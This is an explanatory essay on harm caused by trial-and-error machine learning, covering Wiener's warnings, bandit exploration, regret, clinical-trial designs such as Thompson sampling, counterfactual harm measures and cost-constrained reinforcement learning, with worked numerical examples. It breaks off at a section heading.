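# Harm from trial-and-error learning by machines, and how much of it can be accepted

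## Why a machine that learns by trying can do harm

A machine that learns by trial and error tries actions, records how well each one turns out, and comes to favour those that worked. Engineers use the method because it can find solutions that nobody knows how to write down in advance. But some trials fail, and a failure on a public road or in a hospital ward can injure or kill someone. Engineers have looked for ways to reduce that harm. Whether the benefits of what a machine learns can justify the remaining harm is a moral question of a kind that people faced before such machines existed.

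In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, the British mathematician Alan Turing imagined building an artificial person out of cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, and Turing wrote that the danger to the ordinary citizen "would be serious". He proposed starting instead with a brain that had almost no body and letting it practise on games, languages, cryptography and mathematics, where a wrong attempt may waste time but hurts nobody.

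Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), considered a case in which a machine's learning could not so easily be confined to a harmless setting. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes the checkers programs of the day. Such a program gave numerical weights to factors such as the pieces it had gained and its freedom to move, and it played the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing and worked out which weights would have matched the record of won games more closely. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener then supposed that somebody would use a learning machine to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. The machine could not train on real wars, because enough experience "would probably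 see humanity already wiped out" and because the weapons would have changed before it had learned enough. It would have to train on war games instead. But if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, Wiener warned, the machine may learn to win on points while the country loses everything else, including its survival.

He returned to the point four years later in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report. He said that an expert is someone with experience, and that nobody has experience of a war in which both sides use atomic weapons. Whoever designs the war game must therefore make up the criterion for success, with no real case to check it against. A chess programmer doesn't have this problem because the rules of chess define winning.

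Designers who train a machine in the real setting expose people to its mistakes. Training it in a substitute setting spares those people, but the machine then learns whatever the substitute happens to reward.

### Exploration and exploitation

The modern form of trial-and-error learning is reinforcement learning. A *policy* is the rule by which a learning system picks its action in each situation. The *reward* is the number the system is designed to maximize. For example, a delivery robot might earn ten points for each parcel and lose one for each minute on the way. Nobody tells the robot which action is right, so it tries some and adjusts its policy in the direction that seems to raise the total. If the designers forgot to subtract points for running over someone's foot, doing so doesn't lower the total, and the learning process does not discourage it.

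At each step, the system can *exploit*, choosing the action that looks best given what it knows, or *explore*, choosing a less familiar action partly to find out what it does. One of the simplest methods exploits most of the time and picks an action at random in a small fraction of cases. A car that made ten decisions a second and explored in one of every hundred would still explore every ten seconds on average.

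Researchers study the choice between the two in a simplified form called the *bandit problem*. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) explains that the name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. The learner has K options and T rounds. In each round it picks one option and receives a reward drawn at random from that option's fixed distribution. The learner does not know the distributions and sees only the result of the option it picked. Slivkins's first example is a news website that chooses a headline for each visitor and scores 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The site never learns whether the visitor would have clicked on a different headline.

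A learner has to explore, even though exploring can hurt people, because one that always chooses the option that has done best so far can stay with a worse option forever. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) repeats the classic demonstration of this, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose treatment A cures 70% of patients and treatment B cures 50%. A learner tries each once and from then on gives whichever has the better average so far. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, A fails on its first patient and B succeeds. A's average is then zero, while B's can never fall to zero because it includes one success. The learner never gives A again, since its own records always show B as better, and about 200 fewer of every 1,000 later patients are cured than would have been with A.

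Starting with more data makes a learner less likely to get stuck on a worse option, but doesn't rule it out. According to Banihashem and colleagues, earlier work shows that such failures remain substantially likely even after many initial samples of each option. A little optimism about untried options doesn't help much either. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) considers people who choose in turn, each seeing the earlier results, and lets η measure how wide a margin of error they allow around their estimates. The probability that nearly all of them end up choosing the worse option is at least e^(−O(η)), so it becomes small only when the margin is large. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) looks at problems where the result of one option also carries information about others, and finds that an exploit-only learner can still stick permanently to a "decoy", a worse option whose actual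 payoffs fit a false theory in which it is the best one. Every further result agrees with the false theory, so the learner has no reason to drop it.

People who explore only for their own benefit may not explore enough for the group. The 2026 paper shows this in a model where every newcomer makes several choices in a row and so has a selfish reason to experiment early on. For any fixed number of choices per person, the group gets stuck on the worse option with positive probability in every instance of the problem, and the expected total shortfall grows in proportion to time. This holds whether a person cares about the sum of their results, the best of them or the worst of them. The paper connects the last case with drivers who use an autopilot and mainly want to avoid crashing. The model is very simplified, with two real options, a small penalty for each try and a history that everybody can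 read, but it suggests that somebody has to arrange for exploration whose benefit goes mostly to others.

An exploit-only learner, which always picks the option that looks best so far, can sometimes do well without the risk of deliberate exploration. This can happen when the people it serves differ enough from one another that it ends up trying different options anyway. It can also happen when there are very many options and the *horizon*, the number of future decisions that count toward its results, is short. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that pure exploitation beat the leading methods in several settings of this second kind. It dropped some good options after one bad try, but plenty of good ones were left. A site with thousands of headlines may therefore need little deliberate exploration, but a hospital with two drugs usually can't rely on this, because dropping the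 better drug would leave only the worse one.

### The algorithm's search and the designers' search

So far the learner has been an algorithm that picks one action after another. Its designers also learn by trial and error. They choose a reward, a set of sensors and a training method, put the resulting system into use, and change it when they receive reports of trouble. Each trial tests a whole system and may last for months and involve thousands of people. In this argument, a *casualty* is someone seriously harmed either by an exploratory action of the algorithm or by a system that its designers released in order to learn from its use.

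Exploration by a machine is often confused with exploration by the company that deploys it. Suppose a company fixes the policy of its driverless taxis before they leave the depot, so that no taxi experiments. The company can truthfully say that its cars do not explore. But if it sends them out to discover where they fail, and one of them hits a pedestrian, that harm results from the company's exploration. Switching off the random choices in the software did not protect the pedestrian. It may even have made a fault harder to remove, since every taxi in the fleet has the same policy and none of them will drift away from it.

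Wiener also saw danger in how slow the designers' search is. People may understand how a machine performed a task only long after it has finished, when their criticism can be too late to help. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener's short book from the same period as the magazine interview, describes the remedy as feedback. People can usually compare each intermediate result with what they expected and turn back. They lose that chance if they build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it reaches its goal. Wiener added that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle that let him take over when he saw a tree coming.

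### What simulators remove and what they leave

Today, Turing's roaming machine could learn in a simulated countryside. A *simulator* is a program that computes what would happen if the machine took a given action, and a simulated car can crash a million times without hurting anyone. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on moving robots from simulation into the world, notes that modern simulators compress hours of real-world experience into minutes on ordinary consumer graphics cards. The case for simulation is very strong early in learning, when a policy is little better than random and its actions are most erratic.

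However, what a machine learns in simulation may not work in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) states that no simulator is perfect, and argues that the gap between simulation and reality is made up of many smaller gaps, each due to a physical mechanism that the simulation fails to copy accurately. A simulator can get both friction and the glare on a camera lens wrong, for example, and correcting the friction does not correct the glare. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), agents trained in simulation and then tested on two systems with real-world factors scored below 0.03 on a human-normalised scale, where 1 usually stands for human performance. This result comes from one benchmark platform, and many robots have crossed the gap much more successfully, but it shows that good performance in simulation is not enough to predict how a machine will behave in the real world.

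*SPiDR* tries to make a machine careful where its simulator is unreliable. It trains the policy across many randomly varied versions of the simulator and measures how much their predictions of what will happen next differ. Where they differ a lot, the method adds a penalty to its estimate of how unsafe an action is, which steers the policy towards situations that all the versions predict alike. The paper reports that robots trained this way stayed within their safety limits in simulated and real tasks, even when simulator and reality differed severely. This is real progress on the errors that the designers thought to vary, but the method can do less about a factor that every version leaves out, because all the versions then make the same wrong prediction.

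*Real-DRL* (2025) divides the factors that govern a machine's behaviour into knowns, such as Newton's laws; known unknowns, such as noise whose average and spread nobody has measured; and unknown unknowns. A programmer can write Newton's laws into a simulator and vary the noise over a plausible range, but cannot include factors that nobody has thought of. Wiener had earlier made much the same objection to "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly. He considered them legitimate and useful against a danger that people already understand, but of very little value against one they have not recognised. Human behaviour causes a related problem. Pedestrians, patients and pupils react to the machine, and until it has encountered them, a simulator has to rely on somebody's guess about how they will react.

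Simulation prevents most of the early casualties, but the machine still has to be tried in the real world for the first time. Where one mistake can kill, it has to be safe on that first trial, before any real-world results can confirm that it is.

### Three kinds of loss

Such trials can cause three kinds of loss, which a single reward number does not distinguish. A *missed benefit* is the gap between what someone got and what the best option would have given, as when a reader sees a dull headline or a patient takes ten days to recover instead of six. A *reversible harm* is damage that a later action can repair, such as a dented door or a wrong charge that the bank refunds. An *irreparable loss* is one that no later action can repair, such as death. The same event can fall into different categories depending on the circumstances. A refund after a month repairs the harm to a large shop but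 may come too late for a tenant who has lost a flat over the missing rent.

The distinction between missed benefits and irreparable losses matters because a learner makes up for early losses by choosing better later. This is reasonable for missed benefits, particularly when the same people are still there to benefit from the improvement, but later choices cannot make up for an irreparable loss. The bandit problem assumes that every option remains available after a bad result, so the gambler can always pull again. A person who dies in round 12 does not benefit from what the learner does in round 13, and some of learning theory's usual guarantees also fail when a loss cannot be undone.

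Refusing to explore does not prevent irreparable loss, however. In the example of treatments A and B, if the disease kills everyone who is not cured, 200 of every 1,000 patients who miss the better drug die because the learner stopped trying it. They are not casualties in the sense defined above, since no experiment harmed them. Counting only the deaths that experiments cause therefore leaves out these deaths, which are the main argument for experimenting.

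Three examples show the limits of the subject. First, a car on a familiar route crashes because a sensor fails. The car was doing what looked best given what it knew, so the algorithm was not exploring, and the crash is an ordinary engineering accident. But if the company put the car on the road partly to find such faults, the crash is harm from the designers' own trial and error. Companies seldom have only one motive, and a fleet that earns fares also sends back data. One workable test is whether the company would have released the car at that stage if it had received no data back.

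Suppose a car with working sensors has a well-tried way of merging into traffic but tries an unfamiliar one to see whether it is faster. This is exploration in the strict sense. The car might save a few seconds on each later merge, but the trial risks the life of the driver in the next lane, who gains almost nothing from it.

A recommender that shows a viewer an untested item is also exploring in the strict sense. The viewer nearly always loses only a few seconds that could have been better spent, and few people would want a rule against that. But the algorithm has data on the viewer's clicks, not on the viewer, so if the item is a video about extreme dieting and the viewer is recovering from anorexia, showing it can do harm that the reward doesn't measure.

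## Regret: how learning theory counts the cost of trying

A medical trial costs lives when it gives patients the worse of two treatments. Stopping the trial too early also costs lives if doctors then settle on the wrong one. Learning theory adds these costs together in a single number called *regret*, the total shortfall between what a learner obtained and what the best option would have given. The American statistician Herbert Robbins set up the problem in this form in 1952. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, write the regret over T rounds as

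R_T = T × μ* − E[y₁ + y₂ + … + y_T]

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, y₁ is the reward in round 1 and so on, and E stands for the average over all the ways chance could make the run turn out.

Suppose 70% and 50% are now the survival rates for treatments A and B, and 1,000 patients need treatment. If everyone received A, 700 would survive on average. A doctor who tosses a coin for each patient would save 600 on average, so the regret is 100 deaths. This equals the gap between the survival rates, 0.2, times the 500 patients who get the worse treatment. The 300 people who die even when everyone gets A don't count toward the regret, because neither treatment would have lowered that total.

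Nobody can calculate regret while a trial is running, because the formula requires the true survival rates. Mathematicians use regret to compare rules for choosing treatments, by working out how each rule would perform for every possible pair of rates.

### Why some regret is unavoidable

Robbins found a rule for two options whose average regret per round, R_T/T, falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) points out that any such rule must keep sampling every option forever, even those that look bad. A rule that permanently drops an option can get stuck on a worse one, as the exploit-only learner did, and then its average regret never falls to zero.

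The sampling can become rare, however, and *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011) gives a simple sketch of how rare. A learner explores for s rounds out of n, then sticks with the option that did best. Exploring causes a loss proportional to s. If the results mislead the learner, which happens with probability p, it loses an amount proportional to n. Each extra batch of tests cuts p by roughly the same factor, so when n grows tenfold, one more batch of fixed size is enough to keep p × n about the same. The necessary exploration therefore grows with the logarithm of n.

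Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no rule can do better than this in the long run. Their theorem covers rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the true success rates are. It needs this condition because a rule that always picks A has no regret at all when A happens to be better. For all the rules it covers, the ratio R_T / log T is eventually at least

the sum, over every worse option a, of (μ* − μ_a) / KL(θ_a, θ*).

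The numerator is the gap between the best option and option a. The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results from option a show that they don't come from the best option. It is about 0.087 for B against A. Dividing the natural logarithm of T by this number gives the minimum number of patients who must receive B, about 79 when T is 1,000 and 132 when T is 100,000. Multiplying by the gap of 0.2 gives 16 and 26 deaths.

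Similar treatments are harder to tell apart. Halving the gap cuts the divergence to roughly a quarter, so the long-run regret doubles. But for a fixed number of patients, a very small gap can't cause much regret, because choosing the worse treatment makes little difference. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that if the amount of testing suits the gap, regret is at most on the order of √T, whatever the size of the gap.

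### Explore, then commit

The most natural rule is to run a test and then act on the result. The doctor gives each treatment to n patients, compares the numbers of survivors (tossing a coin if they are equal), and gives the winner to everyone else. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, write the regret of this rule as

gap × [n + (T − 2n) × probability of picking the worse treatment].

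The n inside the brackets is the number of patients who receive the worse treatment during the test. The T − 2n patients treated after the test receive it only if the test result leads the doctor to choose it.

With n = 50, A has on average 10 more survivors than B in the test, and the standard deviation of this difference is √(50 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)) = √23, or about 4.8. B comes out ahead only if chance shifts the difference by more than 10 in B's favor, which is 2.09 standard deviations. Under a bell curve, the probability of that is about 1.85%. The regret is then 0.2 × (50 + 900 × 0.0185), or about 13 deaths.

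| Patients tested on each treatment | Extra deaths in the test | Chance of picking the worse treatment | Extra deaths afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind choice) | 0 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 5 | 7.0% | 13.3 | 18.3 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.9% | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.3 | 20.3 |

Using exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve approximation raises each total by less than one death. The best test size is close to 50 patients on each treatment. A smaller test saves lives during the trial but loses more afterwards. A test of 100 on each treatment leads to ten more deaths during the trial, and the added certainty barely helps later patients.

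The total of 13 is lower than the 16 deaths that the Lai–Robbins formula gives for 1,000 patients. The two figures are consistent because the theorem describes what happens as T grows without limit, and Garivier and colleagues note that algorithms often fall below the formula over shorter runs. The choice of 50 also relied on knowing that the gap was 0.2.

With 100,000 patients instead of 1,000, the best test size rises only to about 140 to 145 patients on each treatment, and the total regret to about 33 deaths. The expected number of extra deaths in the test rises from 10 to about 28, so a hundred times as many patients justify about three times as many extra deaths in the test. Total regret falls from about one death per 75 patients to one per 3,000. With only 100 patients in all, the best test would include about a dozen on each treatment.

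The "optimal" number of casualties therefore depends on the horizon. *N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* describes the extreme case, in which a trial enrols every patient who will ever have a rare disease. Half of them get the ineffective treatment, and nobody is left to benefit from the answer, so the patients as a group do no better than if their doctors had guessed. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* gives the general calculation for a population of N patients. It adds the expected gain for patients in the trial to the expected gain for the rest, who all receive whichever treatment looks better after the trial, and averages the total over prior beliefs about how well each treatment works.

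Whoever runs a trial can justify more casualties by claiming a longer horizon, though in the example, multiplying the horizon by 100 justifies only about 18 more deaths in the test. That result assumes the doctor knows the size of the gap between the treatments but not which one is better. Garivier and colleagues consider a test of fixed size hopeless when the gap is unknown, because there is no reasonable way to choose the size. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* suggests T^(2/3), which makes average regret fall as the horizon grows, whatever the gap. With 100,000 patients, that means testing each treatment on about 2,150 people, which leads to about 430 deaths if the gap is in fact 0.2.

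Regret is much lower when the length of the test depends on the results. Garivier and colleagues give a rule that alternates between the two options until the difference in their averages passes a threshold, which shrinks as data accumulate, and then commits to the better performer. Its regret again grows logarithmically. However, they also prove that when rewards follow a bell curve, any rule of this type has at least twice the lowest achievable long-run regret, because it can't switch if the chosen option later performs poorly. In their experiments over short horizons, the stop-and-commit rule does very well and shows no such disadvantage.

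### Thompson sampling

In 1933, before the theory of regret existed, William Thompson proposed a rule that never finally commits to one treatment. The share of patients on each treatment would follow the current probability that it is the better one. He wanted to save "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment", as *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) quotes him. The modern version assigns each patient at random, but the American statistician Don Berry, in the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012), observes that Thompson spoke of fixing a fraction of patients and did not quite say that each one should be randomized.

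The computer starts by treating every survival rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each treatment. After r survivors and s deaths on a treatment, the probabilities it assigns to that treatment's possible survival rates follow the Beta(r + 1, s + 1) distribution, a curve that narrows as results come in. For the next patient, it draws one random survival rate from each treatment's curve and chooses the treatment with the higher draw. It then updates that treatment's curve with the result and repeats the process. A treatment that is probably worse still has some chance of being chosen, but that chance shrinks as the evidence against it grows.

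Suppose A fails on its first patient and B succeeds. After this unlucky start, a learner that only exploits never gives A again. Thompson sampling now has Beta(1, 2) for A and Beta(2, 1) for B, so the probability that A is better is 1/6. The next patient therefore gets A with probability 1/6, and A's estimate can recover. Ren and Zhang report that mathematicians have proved that Thompson sampling reaches the Lai–Robbins bound in the long run for a broad family of reward distributions, including simple success and failure. Some versions of the *upper confidence bound* method, which Lai and Robbins introduced, also reach it. This method picks the option with the highest value that is still plausible given the data, so an option gets another try either because it did well or because few patients have had it.

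These guarantees concern averages, so a single trial can still go badly. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) discusses simulations by Thall and colleagues with at most 200 patients. In some of their scenarios, Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one. Equal randomisation very rarely produces so large an imbalance. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) finds that the danger is greatest when the treatments differ little. It proposes giving some prior weight to the possibility that they don't differ. Full weight gives equal randomisation, and zero weight gives ordinary Thompson sampling. The danger is less serious than it sounds because an imbalance causes the fewest extra deaths when the treatments are nearly equal. But a trial's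 organisers run it only once, so they can't rely on an average over thousands of runs.

### Better care in the trial, weaker evidence afterwards

Villar and colleagues simulated how such rules would affect patients and the evidence. In their basic design, 148 patients receive either a control treatment with a 30% success rate or a new one with a 50% success rate. They chose 148 so that equal randomisation would have about 80% *power*, meaning that a standard statistical test would detect that the new treatment is better in about 80% of trials. They ran each rule 10,000 times.

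They tested equal randomisation, Thompson sampling (in a version that adapts slowly at first), pure exploitation and the Gittins index. The Gittins index, which John Gittins and David Jones published in 1974, scores each treatment by combining its success rate so far with the value of learning more about it. For example, a treatment with one success and one failure scores 0.78, while one with three of each scores 0.70 because there is less left to learn about it.

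| Rule | Patients on the better treatment | Average successes (of 148) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 59.2 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 69% | 64.9 | 80% |
| Pure exploitation | 78% | 67.8 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 100% | 74.0 | – |

The Gittins index saves 11 more patients than equal randomisation and comes within 4 of the ideal, but more than 6 in 10 of its trials fail to show that the new treatment works. It assigns an average of only 19 patients to the control treatment, too few for a reliable comparison. It also exaggerates the advantage of the treatment it favours, because a treatment that does worse than its true average early on gets no more patients, so its record can't improve. Thompson sampling loses very little statistical power but raises the false positive rate from about 5% to nearly 7%. Pure exploitation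 settles on the wrong treatment in 17% of trials.

A rough calculation shows how much later patients could lose because of the reduced power. Suppose that doctors adopt the new treatment only if the trial detects its advantage. The Gittins index lowers the probability of detection by 44.5 percentage points, and each later patient who misses the new treatment has a 20-point lower chance of success. The expected loss is 0.445 × 0.2, or about 0.09 successes per later patient, so about 125 later patients are enough to cancel out the 11 successes gained in the trial. The Gittins index would therefore do more harm than good for a common disease, but it might be worth using for a rare one. Villar and colleagues make a similar point with a simulated trial of only 80 patients and four treatments. Equal randomisation had just 30% power there, so a rule that favoured patients in the trial had less power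 to lose.

The conflict is weaker in some designs. In a trial of 423 patients, where three treatments had a 30% success rate and one had 50%, Thompson sampling raised the number of successes from 148 to 172 and the power from 81% to 88%. It moved patients away from the poor experimental treatments while leaving enough on the control. Villar and colleagues modified the Gittins index so that one patient in four always received the control treatment, which raised successes to 182 and power to 93%. Reserving part of the trial for comparison removed most of the conflict, but these rules still need each patient's result before the next patient arrives, which isn't possible for many diseases.

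No rule can avoid a conflict between low regret and precise estimates. Dai, Gradu and Harshaw (2023), in *CLIP-OGD*, prove that if a rule keeps regret within the order of T^q for every well-behaved sequence of patients, with q below 1, then on some sequences the variance of its estimate of the treatment effect shrinks no faster than 1/T^q, compared with 1/T in an ordinary experiment. Suppose q is one half. With 10,000 patients and a fixed gap, the rule can give only roughly 100 of them the worse treatment, and no statistical method can get more information about that treatment than those 100 patients provide. Halving the error then takes sixteen times as many patients instead of four. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves a related result for settings where one person's treatment affects others, such as a social network: if estimates have the usual precision, regret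 must grow in proportion to T.

The allocation that gives the most precise estimates can even put more patients on the worse treatment. In *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026) restate the classical result that a researcher who wants accurate success rates should divide patients in proportion to the standard deviation of each treatment's outcomes. For A and B, this puts about 52% of patients on B, whose results vary slightly more. Lin and colleagues propose rules that combine a regret-minimising method, such as Thompson sampling, with this kind of allocation. They prove that the combined loss shrinks as fast as it would under the best fixed allocation chosen with full knowledge of the treatments. Somebody must still decide how much extra accuracy would justify putting one more patient on the worse treatment, because no theorem determines this.

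Villar and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had applied the full bandit theory to a real clinical trial, although trials had been its standard example for decades. Berry recalls in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* that he considered bandits ideal models for trials, but clinical researchers strongly disagreed. Technology companies had fewer doubts about using bandits, and Lin and colleagues mention a Netflix experiment on prepaid cards that assigned about 125,000 visitors adaptively over two months. A visitor who sees the less effective offer loses little, and the company can measure its loss in money.

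### What regret leaves out

Regret compares each person's treatment with the best option, regardless of what would have happened to them without the experiment. Suppose hospitals already use B, and A is new. In the test with 50 patients on each treatment, those on B miss a better drug, but they get the care they would have had anyway. If instead hospitals already use A and B is new, the 50 patients on B have a lower chance of survival than ordinary care would have given them, and the trial is expected to cause 10 deaths among them. The regret is 13 deaths in both cases. Many people would still judge the trials differently, because the first withholds a benefit that nobody yet knew about, while the second injures patients.

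The formula also adds up losses without recording whose they are. Ten deaths among volunteers count the same as ten among people who never heard of the experiment. A later section covers how regret divides among groups. Regret also doesn't separate kinds of loss that the reward combines. If the delivery robot loses one point for a late parcel and one for a bruised foot, its regret is the same whether it delays a hundred parcels or bruises a hundred feet. Designers can set the weights differently, but the theory doesn't specify which weights to use.

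*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example of two treatments that most doctors would distinguish but that are equal in regret. The disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. Choosing either treatment over the other therefore incurs no regret. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

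### Harm against a reference action

Richens and colleagues measure harm by comparing each person's outcome with what would have happened under a default action, such as no treatment. The change in expected welfare is then the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Both raise expected welfare by 0.3, to 0.8, so a system that maximises expected welfare ranks them equally. To make the system choose treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract an additional penalty of λ times the expected harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 still scores 0.8, but treatment 2 drops to 0.7.

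Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to a series of decisions. They define the *harm rate* of an action a as the probability that a person in a given state does worse under a than under a reference action a′. The system then maximises, over time,

R_t(a) = Y_t(a) − β × HR(X_t; a, a′)

where Y_t(a) is the outcome at time t, X_t is the person's state, HR is the harm rate and β is the price of harm. Li and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with four invented patients who each have two treatment decisions. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient does worse than on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the harm rate to a quarter. Regret would count the second plan as a loss of one point.

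Their method learns from existing records, so it doesn't experiment on anyone. It estimates the harm rate for each recorded decision, subtracts the penalty from the recorded outcome, and then trains an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the adjusted outcomes. They applied it to five years of monthly records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with four possible drug combinations. A policy that ignored harm reached an outcome score of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. Under one set of assumptions, the score fell to 5.32 and the harm rate to 12% with β = 3, and to 5.10 and 6.5% with β = 7. The treatment pattern in the records did worse on both measures, with a score of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%. Li and colleagues describe the outcome under the higher penalties as comparable to that of the policy that ignored harm, but it is 13% to 19% lower, and a patient might not consider that difference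 small.

The estimates also rest on an assumption that no data can test, because nobody can give the same patient both treatments and compare the results. Suppose 70% of patients in a trial survive on A and 50% on B. A may save everyone B would have saved, plus another 20% of patients. But the results are equally consistent with 30% of patients dying on A who would have lived on B. The harm rate of the better drug could therefore be anything from 0% to 30%. Li and colleagues assume a correlation between each person's two possible outcomes and try several values. Their method reduced harm at every value they tried. But the table shows the same harm rate for the harm-blind policy each time, even though their formula makes that rate depend on the correlation, so it is hard to tell how much the assumption matters.

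The choice of reference causes another difficulty. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a case with three ways to manage latent tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the others still have the latent disease.
- Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
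- Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the others with a less resistant form, which is still worse than latent disease.

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, would leave most patients worse off than with no treatment, even though each switch looked acceptable. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average welfare, which can't produce such a cycle. If the six possible outcomes score from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects, all three options average 3.5. But average welfare also doesn't distinguish between the two treatments of Richens and colleagues.

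Fixing the reference in advance prevents the circle, because each action then has one score and the actions can be ranked. It doesn't settle which reference is right, and the harm rate still counts a rash and a death as one harm each. Li and colleagues also define a *harm value* that measures how much worse off people are, which suits cases where injuries differ widely in severity. Reporting either measure beside regret would at least distinguish a trial that withholds an unproven benefit from one that leaves people worse off than ordinary care would.

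With a penalty, a large enough gain in reward can still outweigh any amount of harm. Designers who find that unacceptable can instead set a maximum, δ, and look for the best policy whose expected total harm stays below it. Li and colleagues show that, for a suitable δ, this gives the same policy as a penalty with a given β. The two methods differ in whether designers state in advance how much each harm counts against reward or how much total harm they will allow.

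## Limits on harm while a machine learns

To set a maximum on harm, designers have to count harm separately from reward. Each action then produces two numbers, a reward r and a cost c, and the learning system looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

This is a *constrained Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. The cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and d is the *cost limit*, the amount of counted harm that the designers allow. No theorem determines d, so Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) call it "a human-selected hyperparameter" in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, meaning a setting that people choose before training starts.

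They prefer limits to penalties for two reasons. First, nobody can work out before training which penalty will make the machine safe enough. If the penalty is too small, the machine learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the machine may learn nothing. Second, even if a fixed penalty produces a safe final policy, the machine may violate its safety requirements during training. They add that reducing a risk beyond a certain point usually brings no useful gain. This is plausible for a rule about distance, since a robot that keeps three metres away from people is hardly safer than one that keeps two. It is much less plausible for injuries, because preventing the tenth matters as much as preventing the first.

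Critics object that somebody still has to write the cost function. If the designers forget to include bruised feet, a robot can keep bruising feet without exceeding its limit. On this view, limits only move the problem from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes safety rules easier to learn and to reuse. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. Neither reply addresses harms that nobody has thought to count, but penalties have the same weakness, so the objection gives no reason to prefer them.

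### The price hidden in a limit

Suppose a delivery robot can follow two policies. Policy A delivers 100 parcels a day with 4 collisions, and policy B delivers 80 parcels with 1 collision. The designers set a limit of 2 collisions a day on average. If the robot uses A on a fraction p of days and B on the rest, it averages 4p + (1 − p) collisions a day. This equals 2 when p is one third, and the robot then delivers about 87 parcels a day on average. Switching from B to A adds 20 parcels and 3 collisions, so raising the limit by one collision a day would let the robot deliver 20/3, or about 6.7, more parcels a day.

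This exchange rate between harm and performance is the *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ. It replaces the limit with a single score for the robot to maximise:

parcels − λ × (collisions − 2).

When λ is 20/3, both policies score about 87. When λ is 6, A scores 88 and B scores 86, so the robot always uses A and has 4 collisions a day. When λ is 7, A scores 86 and B scores 87, so it always uses B and has 1 collision a day. A small change in the penalty moves the robot from twice the permitted number of collisions to half of it, and no fixed penalty reliably produces the permitted 2.

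*Lagrangian methods* therefore adjust λ during training, raising it when harm is above the limit and lowering it when below. Suppose λ starts at 0 and rises or falls each day by the number of collisions above or below the limit of 2. The robot uses A for four days while λ climbs to 8. It then uses B for two days while λ falls to 6, and returns to A. From the fourth day on, it uses A one day in three and averages exactly 2 collisions a day. But the first three days cause 6 more collisions than the limit allows. A real learner would probably do worse, because it has to learn its policies' collision rates from the collisions it causes.

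The price also depends on how strict the limit is. With a limit of half a collision a day, the robot has to stay in the depot every other day and use B on the rest. It delivers 40 parcels a day on average, and preventing one more collision would now cost 80 parcels. With a limit of 4, the price is zero. A company may refuse to put a price on injuries, but if it accepts a limit of 2, it has decided not to give up 6.7 parcels to prevent one more collision. (A later section covers where societies get their figures for tolerable risk.)

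### Which casualties each kind of limit lets through

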